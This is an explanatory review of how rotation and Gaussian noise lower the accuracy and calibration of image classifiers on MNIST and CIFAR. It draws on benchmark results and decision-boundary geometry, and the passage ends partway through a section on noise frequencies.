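# How rotation and Gaussian noise affect the accuracy and confidence of image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR

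## The datasets, the two shifts and the measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a probability for each label. Today classifiers are nearly always neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled examples. They can be highly accurate on new pictures that resemble their training pictures, but they make more mistakes when pictures change in ways that would hardly bother a person, such as when a digit is tilted or random speckle covers a photograph. The probability of the returned label often falls less than the accuracy does, so anyone who relies on it will trust many wrong answers. Much of what researchers know about this comes from applying two changes that are easy to produce and control, rotation and Gaussian noise, to three collections of very small images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

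### The images and what a classifier returns

MNIST holds 70,000 handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a 28×28 greyscale image of a light stroke on a black background. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 also has 60,000 images of that size, with 600 in each of 100 classes (*Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning*, 2019). All three test sets have 10,000 images, which gives a measured accuracy a standard error of up to half a percentage point. A gap of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence on its own that one network is more accurate than another.

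The network receives an MNIST image as 784 numbers and a CIFAR image as 3,072, one for each pixel in each colour channel. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most programs divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

The network passes these numbers through its layers and ends with one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

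p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) use this form for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, and it is the usual choice. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The prediction stays the same but the confidence rises, which is why a method such as temperature scaling can change confidence without changing accuracy. The softmax also does not measure how much the image resembles the training images, so a digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe will still divide a total probability of one among the ten digits.

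### Rotation and noise

Take the centre of the image as the origin. Rotation by an angle θ moves the point (u, v) to (u′, v′):

```
[u′]   [cos θ   −sin θ] [u]
[v′] = [sin θ    cos θ] [v]
```

To rotate an image by θ, software usually takes each pixel position in the new image and rotates it by −θ to find the corresponding point in the old image. That point usually falls between pixels, so the software interpolates, either by copying the nearest pixel or by averaging the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the closer ones (bilinear interpolation). Averaging slightly blurs thin strokes and fine texture, so a rotated test image differs from the original in sharpness as well as angle. Quarter turns don't cause this blur because they only rearrange the pixels.

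The empty corners are a bigger problem. At 45°, about 17% of the square frame falls outside the original image, and the software must fill it with black, copies of the edge pixels, or a mirror image of the interior. Black fill is invisible on MNIST, where the background is already black. On CIFAR it leaves four dark triangles that the training photographs do not have, and these may cause some of the lost accuracy. If a paper reports only the angle, readers cannot tell whether they did.

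Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel in every channel:

x′ = clip(x + σε)

Here x is the image on the 0-to-1 scale, each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) has the same definition, with σ from 0.004 (about the gap between adjacent intensity levels) to 1.

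Clipping affects MNIST more than you would expect from the formula. Background pixels are 0, so clipping cancels every negative noise draw and keeps the positive ones, which brightens the background by about 0.4σ on average. By contrast, moderate noise is as likely to darken a mid-grey CIFAR pixel as to brighten it.

Noise levels from different papers are easy to misread because some papers give the standard deviation, σ, and others give the variance, σ². Cavey and colleagues describe a "variance" of 0.05 as a realistic amount of noise. Taken literally, that means σ = √0.05, or about 0.22. But their text also uses σ for the variance and at one point conflates the two terms. If 0.05 is instead the standard deviation, the noise is less than a quarter as strong.

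The meaning of σ also depends on the pixel scale. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses σ up to 4, but its pixels run from 0 to 255, so the strongest noise is only about 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale. The values of 5, 15 and 25 in *Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* are presumably on the 0-to-255 scale too, which makes them roughly 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale. Many programs also standardise images before the network receives them, by subtracting the mean of the pixels and dividing by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Noise of 0.1 added after that step is equivalent to only about 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale.

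### Old classes and new classes

Covariate shift changes the input but not its correct label, as when noise is added to a photograph of a cat. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distinguish it from semantic shift, where the input belongs to none of the training classes. For semantic shift, they tested MNIST networks on images from the Not-MNIST dataset, and CIFAR-10 networks on images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

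Under covariate shift, a right answer exists, and the classifier should find it or at least lower its confidence in step with its accuracy. Under semantic shift, every answer is wrong, so accuracy and calibration have no meaning. Ovadia and colleagues therefore report only how confident the networks were and how widely they spread probability across the classes. The literature uses "out-of-distribution" for both kinds of shift. Mu and Gilmer (2019) apply the term to distorted digits in *MNIST-C*, while many papers on detection reserve it for new classes.

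Rotation and noise count as covariate shift only while the original label still fits the image. A 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9, and enough noise makes any image unrecognizable. In such cases, a prediction scored as wrong may be a reasonable reading of the image.

### The measures

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label. The prediction is the class with the highest probability, however high that is, so a classifier's accuracy is the same whether its wrong answers have confidence 0.4 or 0.99.

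Two measures score the whole set of probabilities against the true label, and both are averaged over examples. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Lower is better for both. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 above, the NLL is 0.41 and the Brier score 0.18 if the first class is correct. If the third class is correct, they are 2.41 and 1.33, and with the doubled logits they rise to 4.14 and 1.73. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but the NLL has no upper limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate its average.

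Papers also report Brier scores on two scales. Ovadia and colleagues divide the squared distance by the number of classes, so their values on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, are a tenth of the undivided ones.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities cannot improve their average score by reporting anything else. However, each combines several qualities into one number. Ovadia and colleagues give the standard breakdown of the Brier score as uncertainty (how mixed the labels are overall) minus resolution (how far the predictions separate easy cases from hard ones) plus reliability (how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed frequencies). A better Brier score may therefore come from better predictions, better calibration, or both.

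Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. One sorts the predictions into groups by the confidence of the predicted class, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with weights for group size. Here is a made-up case with 100 predictions:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
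|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| below 0.7 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.095

Overall accuracy is 0.75 and mean confidence is 0.825, so the overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is 0.075. This gap is smaller than the ECE because the classifier is underconfident in the bottom row, which cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

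The grouping has to use the confidence of the predicted class. Ovadia and colleagues' formula sorts by the probability of the *true* class, which is probably a slip in notation, and following it literally would distort the average gap. In the top row of the table, the five wrong answers would have a true-class probability below 0.1 and would move to a bottom group with an accuracy of 0 and a mean confidence of still 0.95. If the right and wrong answers in that row have the same mean confidence, the row's average gap would rise from 0.05 to 0.14 although no prediction has changed.

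ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a classifier can get a perfect ECE by returning the overall class frequencies for every image. On CIFAR-10, this means giving each class a probability of 0.1, which is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than guessing, at 10%. ECE also depends on the number of groups and where their edges lie. It is meaningful only alongside accuracy or a proper score.

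Predictive entropy needs no labels, which makes it useful for semantic shift. It is −Σ p_k ln p_k, where k runs over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally probable (2.30 for ten classes, 4.61 for a hundred). The three-class example above has an entropy of 0.83 out of a possible 1.10. Entropy is not a proper scoring rule either, because it does not depend on whether the prediction is right.

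AUROC measures how well a score, such as confidence, ranks positive cases above negative ones. It is the chance that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Depending on the paper, a positive case may be a correct prediction, an image under covariate shift, or an image from a new class, and a score that does well at one of these can do badly at another. Because AUROC depends only on order, it is not a proper scoring rule, and a network's confidence can rank every correct prediction above every error even when all its probabilities are too high.

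### The ready-made test sets

Anyone can rotate an image or add noise to it, and for years everyone did so in their own way. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out to fix this with ImageNet-C, a distorted copy of the validation images from the much larger ImageNet dataset. They released smaller editions with it, including CIFAR-10-C, and CIFAR-100-C has the same form. There are 15 main types of corruption:

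- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are for tuning, so that nobody has to tune on the test itself. Each type comes at five severities. According to *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the authors' data record, each CIFAR-10-C file starts with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5. There is a file for Gaussian noise but none for rotation.

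The noise in these files is milder than "severity 5" might suggest. YAMLE, a Python library with an adapted copy of the original corruption code, sets σ to 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 for images of up to 32 pixels. For images of ImageNet size, σ runs from 0.08 to 0.38, so the same severity number means very different noise on the two datasets. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) labels σ = 0.1 as mild, 0.3 as moderate and 0.5 as strong. If its pixels run from 0 to 1, its mildest noise equals the strongest in CIFAR-10-C. Cavey and colleagues use a variance of 0.05, which is five times the variance at CIFAR-10-C's top severity.

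An average over CIFAR-10-C is a poor measure of the effect of Gaussian noise, and papers average over different sets of corruption types. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) pools the 15 main types at each severity. Ovadia and colleagues use 16 types. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) counts 18 types but leaves out Gaussian noise for fairness, because its method trains on such noise. Measuring the effect of Gaussian noise requires the results on the Gaussian noise file alone, reported by severity.

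CIFAR-10-P instead tests whether a prediction stays the same under tiny changes to the image. It is a smaller edition of ImageNet-P, whose design Hendrycks and Dietterich describe. Each image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames, and the ten kinds of change include rotation and Gaussian noise. In a rotation sequence, each frame is turned slightly further than the previous one. In a noise sequence, each frame is the clean image plus fresh, faint noise. The main measure is the flip probability, which is how often the predicted class differs from that of the previous frame or, for noise, from that of the clean image. It does not measure accuracy, since a network that classifies a frog as a cat in every frame has a flip probability of zero. The rotation steps are also small, so the results reveal little about large angles.

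Mu and Gilmer made a separate set of corruptions for MNIST. They started with 31 and kept 15, each at a single severity chosen to reduce accuracy while leaving the digit readable, which they checked by eye. The 15 include rotation, shear, scaling and translation, but not plain Gaussian noise. They also include shot noise and impulse noise, but neither is a good substitute. In the method that Mu and Gilmer adapted, shot noise increases with a pixel's brightness and leaves black pixels black, so it would not change the MNIST background, which Gaussian noise fills with speckle. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels fully black or white.

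| Test set | Rotation | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | no | yes, σ from 0.04 to 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10-P | yes, in small steps | yes, very faint |
| MNIST-C | yes, at one severity | no |

The standard test sets cover Gaussian noise on CIFAR and rotation on MNIST. Researchers still make their own test images for large rotations of CIFAR and for Gaussian noise on MNIST. Whether two such results are comparable depends on the filling and interpolation used for rotation, and on the σ and pixel scale used for noise.

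### Two things called "rotated MNIST"

The name "rotated MNIST" refers to two different experiments. The first uses a dataset, often called MNIST-rot, of 12,000 training digits and 50,000 test digits, each rotated by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. The training and test digits come from the same distribution, so there is no shift. The dataset measures how well a network can learn to handle rotation from a limited number of examples, which is why designers of rotation-aware networks like it.

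The other is a stress test for covariate shift. Ovadia and colleagues trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on ordinary MNIST and then tested it on digits rotated by increasing angles. The test measures how the network performs on rotations it was not trained on, where it makes far more errors.

A low error rate on MNIST-rot is therefore not evidence that a network trained on upright digits will classify tilted ones accurately. The same distinction applies to Mu and Gilmer's own benchmark. When they continued training a network on any single corruption, it classified digits with that corruption almost as accurately as clean ones. They concluded that a test of robustness to unfamiliar images is meaningless if the training data contain the corruption.

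## Why rotation lowers accuracy, and by how much

A convolutional network, the usual design for these datasets, can generally recognize a digit that has shifted by a pixel or two. It does much worse on a rotated digit because of the way it applies its filters.

### What happens to a turned stroke

A filter is a small grid of learned weights, often 3×3. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, which records where the filter responds strongly. The filter below responds to vertical strokes:

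```
filter         upright stroke    stroke turned 90°
−1  2  −1        0  1  0            0  0  0
−1  2  −1        0  1  0            1  1  1
−1  2  −1        0  1  0            0  0  0
                 response: 6        response: 0
```

The network uses the same weights at every position, so if the stroke moves two pixels to the right, the 6 moves two places to the right in the feature map. This property is called equivariance to shifts. The network has no such equivariance to rotation, because it slides the filter across the image without turning it. *RRL* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a patch turned by 90° gives its original response only if the filter turns with it.

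Most networks also have filters for horizontal strokes, so a turned stroke activates a different feature. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) reports that ordinary convolutional networks learn rotated copies of the same feature in their early and middle layers. The problem arises when later layers combine these features, because their filters also have a fixed orientation. In an upright 7, a horizontal bar sits above a slanted stroke that starts at the bar's right end. After a quarter turn clockwise, the bar is vertical and the other stroke runs up and to the left from its lower end. The network may detect both strokes but have no later filter that responds to them in that arrangement.

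Retraining experiments support this account. In *RotDCF* (2018), Cheng, Qiu and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 upright digits, and it scored 69.61% on digits rotated by up to 60°. Retraining only the last two layers raised accuracy to 85.90%, so the unchanged convolutional layers must still have carried much of the information needed. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining layers near the output.

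Very small rotations do little harm to accuracy. Many networks have pooling layers, which summarize each small block of a feature map by its maximum or average, so their output changes little when a feature moves by about a pixel. A rotation by θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2). The end of a stroke 10 pixels from the centre therefore moves 0.9 pixels at 5°, 2.6 at 15° and 5.2 at 30°.

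Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, are sensitive to rotation for a related reason. They cut the image into square patches, apply the same learned weights to each patch, and add a code for its position. Rotation rearranges the pixels inside the patches and moves parts of the object to patches with different position codes. *ViT-VS* (2025), a paper on guiding robots by camera, gives these two reasons why vision transformers, including the widely used pretrained model DINOv2, are not rotation invariant.

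*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) directly tests whether pretrained features change with angle. It gave a linear classifier the features of a handwritten character and of a rotated copy, and had it pick the angle from nine choices between 10° and 90°. The classifier was right 78% to 93% of the time across four pretrained image encoders, including DINOv2, compared with 11% for guessing. If rotation left the features unchanged, the classifier could not have beaten guessing. But the test does not measure how many images a classifier built on those features would get wrong.

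### Rotations of up to 30°

The most detailed measurements for small angles come from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated test images by up to 30° in either direction, shifted them by up to about 10% of the image width (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10), and filled the gaps with black. The networks were trained in the standard way, without rotated images.

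The random test measured accuracy after applying a random transformation from the allowed range to each image. The worst-case test tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles (one every 2°), five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly in every combination.

| Change to the test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
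| none | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| random rotation | 95.68% | 75.36% | 67.90% |
| worst rotation | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |
| random shift | 98.61% | 88.54% | 73.24% |
| worst shift | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| worst rotation and shift | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The random rows better indicate performance when nobody is choosing the angles. A random rotation lowers accuracy by under 4 points on MNIST but by 17 on CIFAR-10. It also lowers accuracy on ImageNet, by 8 points, so the problem is not limited to tiny images.

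The worst-case rows are much lower because different images fail at different angles. On CIFAR-10, the model classifies about three quarters of images correctly at a random angle, but only a quarter correctly at all 31 angles. Engstrom and colleagues plotted which angles caused errors for individual images. These angles often formed separate bands with correct predictions in between, so an image classified correctly at 10° and 20° may still be misclassified at 14°.

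Errors also cluster on certain images. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each CIFAR-10 image, and the network got all ten right for 20.13% of the images. That figure would be below 1% if every attempt were independent and had the same 61% chance of being correct.

Rotation and shift can lower accuracy far more together than separately. On MNIST, the worst rotation alone lowers accuracy by 28 points and the worst shift alone by 10, but the worst combination lowers it by 73.

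### Why gradient search misses the worst angle

To find worst-case inputs, researchers usually follow the gradient of the loss, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. They repeatedly change the input a little in the direction that raises the loss. This works well when they can change every pixel separately.

Engstrom and colleagues applied the same idea to rotation and shift, starting from random values and taking 200 gradient steps to increase the loss. On CIFAR-10, this left accuracy at 62.69%, slightly higher than the 60.93% after a single random draw. On MNIST, the gradient steps lowered accuracy more than a single draw did, to 79.84%, but ten random draws lowered it further, to 73.32%.

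Their plots of the loss against angle and shift show why the search fails. The surface has many separate peaks, most of them too low to change the prediction, and an uphill search stops at the nearest one. The MNIST surface has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient barely indicates which direction to search. Earlier work on pixel changes, by contrast, had found that searches from different starting points reach peaks of similar height.

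Rotation and shift together involve only three numbers, so trying a full grid of values is practical. It is also necessary, because relying on the gradient alone would put this CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy at 63% when it is below 3%.

### How much of the loss comes from corners and blur

A network might fail on rotated images because rotation cuts off the corners and slightly blurs the image, rather than because of the new orientation. Quiroga and colleagues note that rotating an MNIST image cuts off almost nothing but black border, so the lost corners hardly matter there, but they could matter a good deal on CIFAR.

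A change of orientation is enough to cause a very large loss of accuracy. Quarter turns show this because they neither blur the image nor leave blank corners. Hao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, on upright CIFAR-10 images. It scored 46.5% on a test set with rotations of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If upright images make up a quarter of that set and the network got about 88% of them right, as a similar ResNet-18 did in *GMR-Conv* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), its accuracy on the turned images was only about 33%.

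Engstrom and colleagues tested the effect of the filling on images that were both rotated and shifted. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 92.62% on unchanged images. Under random rotations and shifts, its accuracy was 60.76% when the gaps were filled with black and 66.42% when they were filled with a mirror image of the picture, so mirror filling recovered less than 6 of the 32 points lost. Worst-case accuracy was lower with mirror filling, at 5.37% compared with 8.08% for black. That difference means little, because they report 2.80% in their main results for what appears to be the same network and the same black-filled test.

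They also put the images on a larger black canvas, so that rotation cut nothing off, and trained a new network on these padded images. Accuracy under random rotation and shift was 70.23%, about 9 points higher than without the canvas. But under the worst rotation without any shift, it was 12.44%, about half the original network's 24.71%. Cropping seems to explain part of the average drop in accuracy, but keeping the whole image does not protect against the worst angles.

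The reflected pieces that mirror filling adds are also unfamiliar to the network. Even networks trained on rotated images were less accurate when tested with a different filling from the one used in training. One such network had a worst-case accuracy of 59.87% with the black filling it had trained on and 40.55% with mirror filling.

Du and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the accuracy loss that remains when orientation matters much less. They built a version of ResNet-18 whose filters have the same weights all the way around each ring, so that turning a filter barely changes it. After training on upright images, its accuracy fell from 88.9% on upright CIFAR-10 to 75.8% on images rotated through the full circle, while the ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 87.7% to 38.4%. The ring-based network's 13-point loss must come largely from the pixel grid, interpolation and corners, and Du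 and colleagues attribute part of it to the black filling at angles such as 45°. If the ordinary network loses about as much to these effects, orientation accounts for most of its 49-point loss. None of these experiments separates the blur from the other side effects.

### Accuracy over the full circle

Kim, Jung and colleagues (*CyCNN*, 2020) trained two convolutional networks on upright images and then rotated each test image by a random angle between 0° and 360°. Du and colleagues tested every image at 10° steps, and Hao and colleagues used arbitrary angles and blacked out everything outside a central circle.

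| Work | Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | VGG19 | 47.20% | 32.56% | 16.73% |
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet56 | 44.11% | 32.05% | 17.00% |
| Quiroga and colleagues | small convolutional networks | about 40% | | |
| Du and colleagues | ResNet-18 | | 38.4% | |
| Hao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | | 38.7% | |
| Hao and colleagues | LeNet-5 | | 18.2% | |

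The MNIST scores look high for networks that have never trained on an upside-down digit. Quiroga and colleagues point out that a 0 looks much the same at any angle, as does a 1 or an 8 when turned upside down. To estimate the effect, suppose a network recognizes every digit within 45° of upright, every 0 at any angle, and every 1 and 8 within 45° of upside down. With equal numbers of each digit, it would score 25% + 7.5% + 5% = 37.5%. If it also guessed a tenth of the remaining images correctly, its total would be about 44%, close to the measured values.

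Most of the loss on MNIST comes after 30°. Cheng and colleagues' network scored 92.61% on digits rotated by up to 30° and 69.61% on digits rotated by up to 60°, so its accuracy between 30° and 60° was about 47% if the angles were evenly spread. Combining this with Kim and colleagues' full-circle scores suggests an average accuracy of about a third beyond 60°, although that estimate mixes different networks and training sets. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues reported 75.36% within 30°, and Du and colleagues reported 38.4% over the full circle. A similar estimate from these two scores gives about 31% beyond 30°.

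After rotation, accuracy is lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but whether it also falls further depends on the network. Quiroga and colleagues found a larger fall on CIFAR-10 and suggested that its images have fewer natural symmetries than digits. Their MNIST networks lost about 55 percentage points. Du and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 49 on CIFAR-10, but it started from only 87.7%, having been trained without the shifts and flips that usually raise CIFAR accuracy.

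Rotation also lowers accuracy on larger photographs. Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on upright ImageNet images, and its accuracy fell from 74.20% to 28.41% when the test images were rotated over the full circle. The loss was much smaller when the training images already had no fixed orientation. Their ResNet-18 lost only about 7 points on a set of aerial photographs and 6 on microscope images of tissue. But it lost 35 points on a small set of aircraft seen from above, so an overhead viewpoint does not by itself prevent a large loss.

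Rotation can also harm the performance of networks pretrained on a large collection of images. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) adapted several pretrained networks to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on both ordinary and rotated images. In further experiments, performance generally dropped as the range of rotations widened.

### When rotation changes the right answer

All these scores treat the upright image's label as the correct answer, which is questionable for an upside-down 6. *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that 6 and 9 are often indistinguishable under rotation, depending on the handwriting, and that perfect accuracy on rotated MNIST is therefore probably unattainable.

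Ambiguity between rotated digits, such as 6 and 9, explains little of the measured loss. When Kim and colleagues trained the same two networks on rotated digits, keeping 6 and 9 as separate classes, the networks scored 99.61% and 99.49% on rotated test digits. A network guessing between two equally likely labels would be wrong half the time, so at most about 1% of the test digits can be truly ambiguous. Handwritten 6s and 9s evidently differ in small details, such as the curve of the tail, that a network can learn.

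A network trained only on upright digits has not learned to use the details that distinguish an upside-down 6 from a 9, so confusing the two is understandable. This affects only about 5% of the test images, because 6s and 9s make up about a fifth of MNIST and a quarter of random angles lie within 45° of upside down. The networks lose more than 50 percentage points of accuracy, so most of their errors are on digits that a person could still identify by tilting their head.

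House numbers are a harder case because printed 6s and 9s can be exact rotations of each other. Kim and colleagues therefore merged the two classes on SVHN. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) removed both digits instead, but an ordinary ResNet still had an error of 5.39% on rotated house numbers, compared with 2.09% on upright ones. That network had presumably trained on rotated images, since the networks that Kim and colleagues trained on upright images got only about 36% of rotated house numbers right.

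The ambiguity between 6 and 9 matters more when there are no labels to separate them. *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) grouped fully rotated MNIST digits by similarity and found low accuracy for both digits. Removing the 9s significantly improved the results of both methods tested.

A network can also be too insensitive to rotation. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (2021) built a test from rotated 6s in which the right label depends on the angle. Fully rotation-invariant networks could not solve it, because they give a 6 and its upside-down copy the same output.

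Rotation rarely changes the correct label of a CIFAR image, since a horse is still a horse upside down. However, few ordinary photographs show a horse or a truck at 180°. Full-circle accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore a fair test of whether a network can recognize objects in any orientation, but a poor estimate of how often it would fail on photographs from a slightly tilted camera. The results within 30° are more useful for that estimate.

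## Why Gaussian noise lowers accuracy, and by how much

Rotation moves the parts of an object to positions and angles that the network's later filters were not trained to detect. Gaussian noise leaves every part in place and changes each pixel only slightly, yet an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than half of its images at σ = 0.1. The reason is easiest to see if we treat each image as a point in space.

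### How far noise moves an image

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the image, so d = 784 for MNIST and d = 3,072 for CIFAR. The network divides this space into regions, one or more per class, and the surfaces between regions of different classes are its decision boundaries. Noise moves the point, and it causes an error when it moves a correctly classified image into another class's region.

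If we ignore clipping for now, the square of each noise value averages σ², so the squared length of the noise vector is close to σ²d and its length is close to σ√d. At σ = 0.1, this length is about 2.8 for MNIST and 5.5 for CIFAR. It varies little because there are so many dimensions, and on CIFAR it almost always lies between 5.3 and 5.8.

Very little of the movement caused by Gaussian noise is towards any particular decision boundary. Along any direction chosen in advance, the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. At σ = 0.1, noise typically moves a CIFAR image 5.5 units in total but only about 0.1 units towards or away from a given boundary.

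If the boundary is flat, the error rate has an exact formula. Let g(x) = w·x + b be the true class's score minus a rival's score, so that the network is right while g(x) is positive. The distance from the image to the boundary is r = g(x)/‖w‖. Then:

```
score gap after noise:   g(x + σε) = g(x) + σ w·ε
spread of the change:    σ w·ε has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖
error rate:              P(σ w·ε < −g(x)) = Φ(−r/σ)
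```

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The number of dimensions no longer appears in the formula.

Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ(−2.33) = 0.01, the boundary is at a distance r = 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy is more than 20 times as far away. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by 0.004, or about one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

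The error rate for this image rises steeply with σ, from about 2 in a million at σ = 0.05 to 1% at 0.1, 12% at 0.2 and 28% at 0.4. It never exceeds 50%, because noise is as likely to push the image away from a flat boundary as towards it. If a network classifies a clean image correctly but misclassifies most noisy copies of it, the image must be near several boundaries or a strongly curved one, or the noise must push more one way than the other.

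### Noise errors and adversarial examples

The formula also predicts how large a change is needed to fool the network on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in a carefully chosen direction, to cause an error. If random noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time and the boundary is flat, a change of length 0.23 in the right direction will always cause an error.

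Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used gradient steps to search for the nearest error and compared its distance with the predicted 2.33σ. Most results were close to the prediction, but each plotted point is a median over a group of 50 images, so the agreement is for typical images. The search can also miss the nearest error and return a distance that is too long.

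For one CIFAR-10 image, the network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.05. From this error rate, the formula gives r = 0.11, and the search found an error at a distance of 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged a large number of the misclassified copies. Each copy was about 2.8 from the original, but most of the noise cancelled out in the average, which was only 0.33 away and still on the wrong side of the boundary.

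Other examples fit less well. In one, the network classified 0.21% of noisy copies as a frog at σ = 0.04. The formula gives a distance of 0.11 to the boundary (the paper's caption has 0.081, which does not follow from those numbers), and the search found an error at 0.16. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a boundary with one wrong class at 0.25, and a search aimed at that class found an error at 0.19. But a search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024. So when an image has many other classes nearby, the rate of one kind of error in noise does not give the distance to the nearest boundary.

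Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for decision boundaries of any shape. If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, that distance is again 0.23. A flat boundary gives the largest median distance the theorem allows, and the five networks they tested came close to that maximum. The theorem bounds the distance only for noisy copies, so the clean image could be further from its nearest error.

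The flat-boundary prediction fails most clearly for networks trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). On CIFAR-10, such a network's nearest errors were further away than its errors in noise implied. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network scored 78.2% in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute this drop to thresholding, in which the network treats each pixel as black or white depending on whether it passes a cut-off. Small changes rarely push a pixel across the cut-off, but noise with σ = 0.3 often does. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) likewise found severe drops in accuracy for adversarially trained networks on the corrupted digits of MNIST-C.

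A single flat boundary does not describe even the ordinary MNIST network. Ford and colleagues took noise with σ = 0.3 and kept only its components along the 100 directions in which the digits vary most, which shortens the noise from about 8.4 to 3.0. With one flat boundary, this could only reduce the errors, but accuracy fell from 96.9% to 63.3%. Unless they rescaled the noise afterwards, which their description does not mention, the boundaries around these digits must have a more complicated shape.

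### The part of the noise that networks react to

The boundary distance r measures how much noise a network tolerates, but it doesn't identify which features of the image make r so small. The frequency account addresses this. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually and form the broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel and form fine texture and sharp edges.

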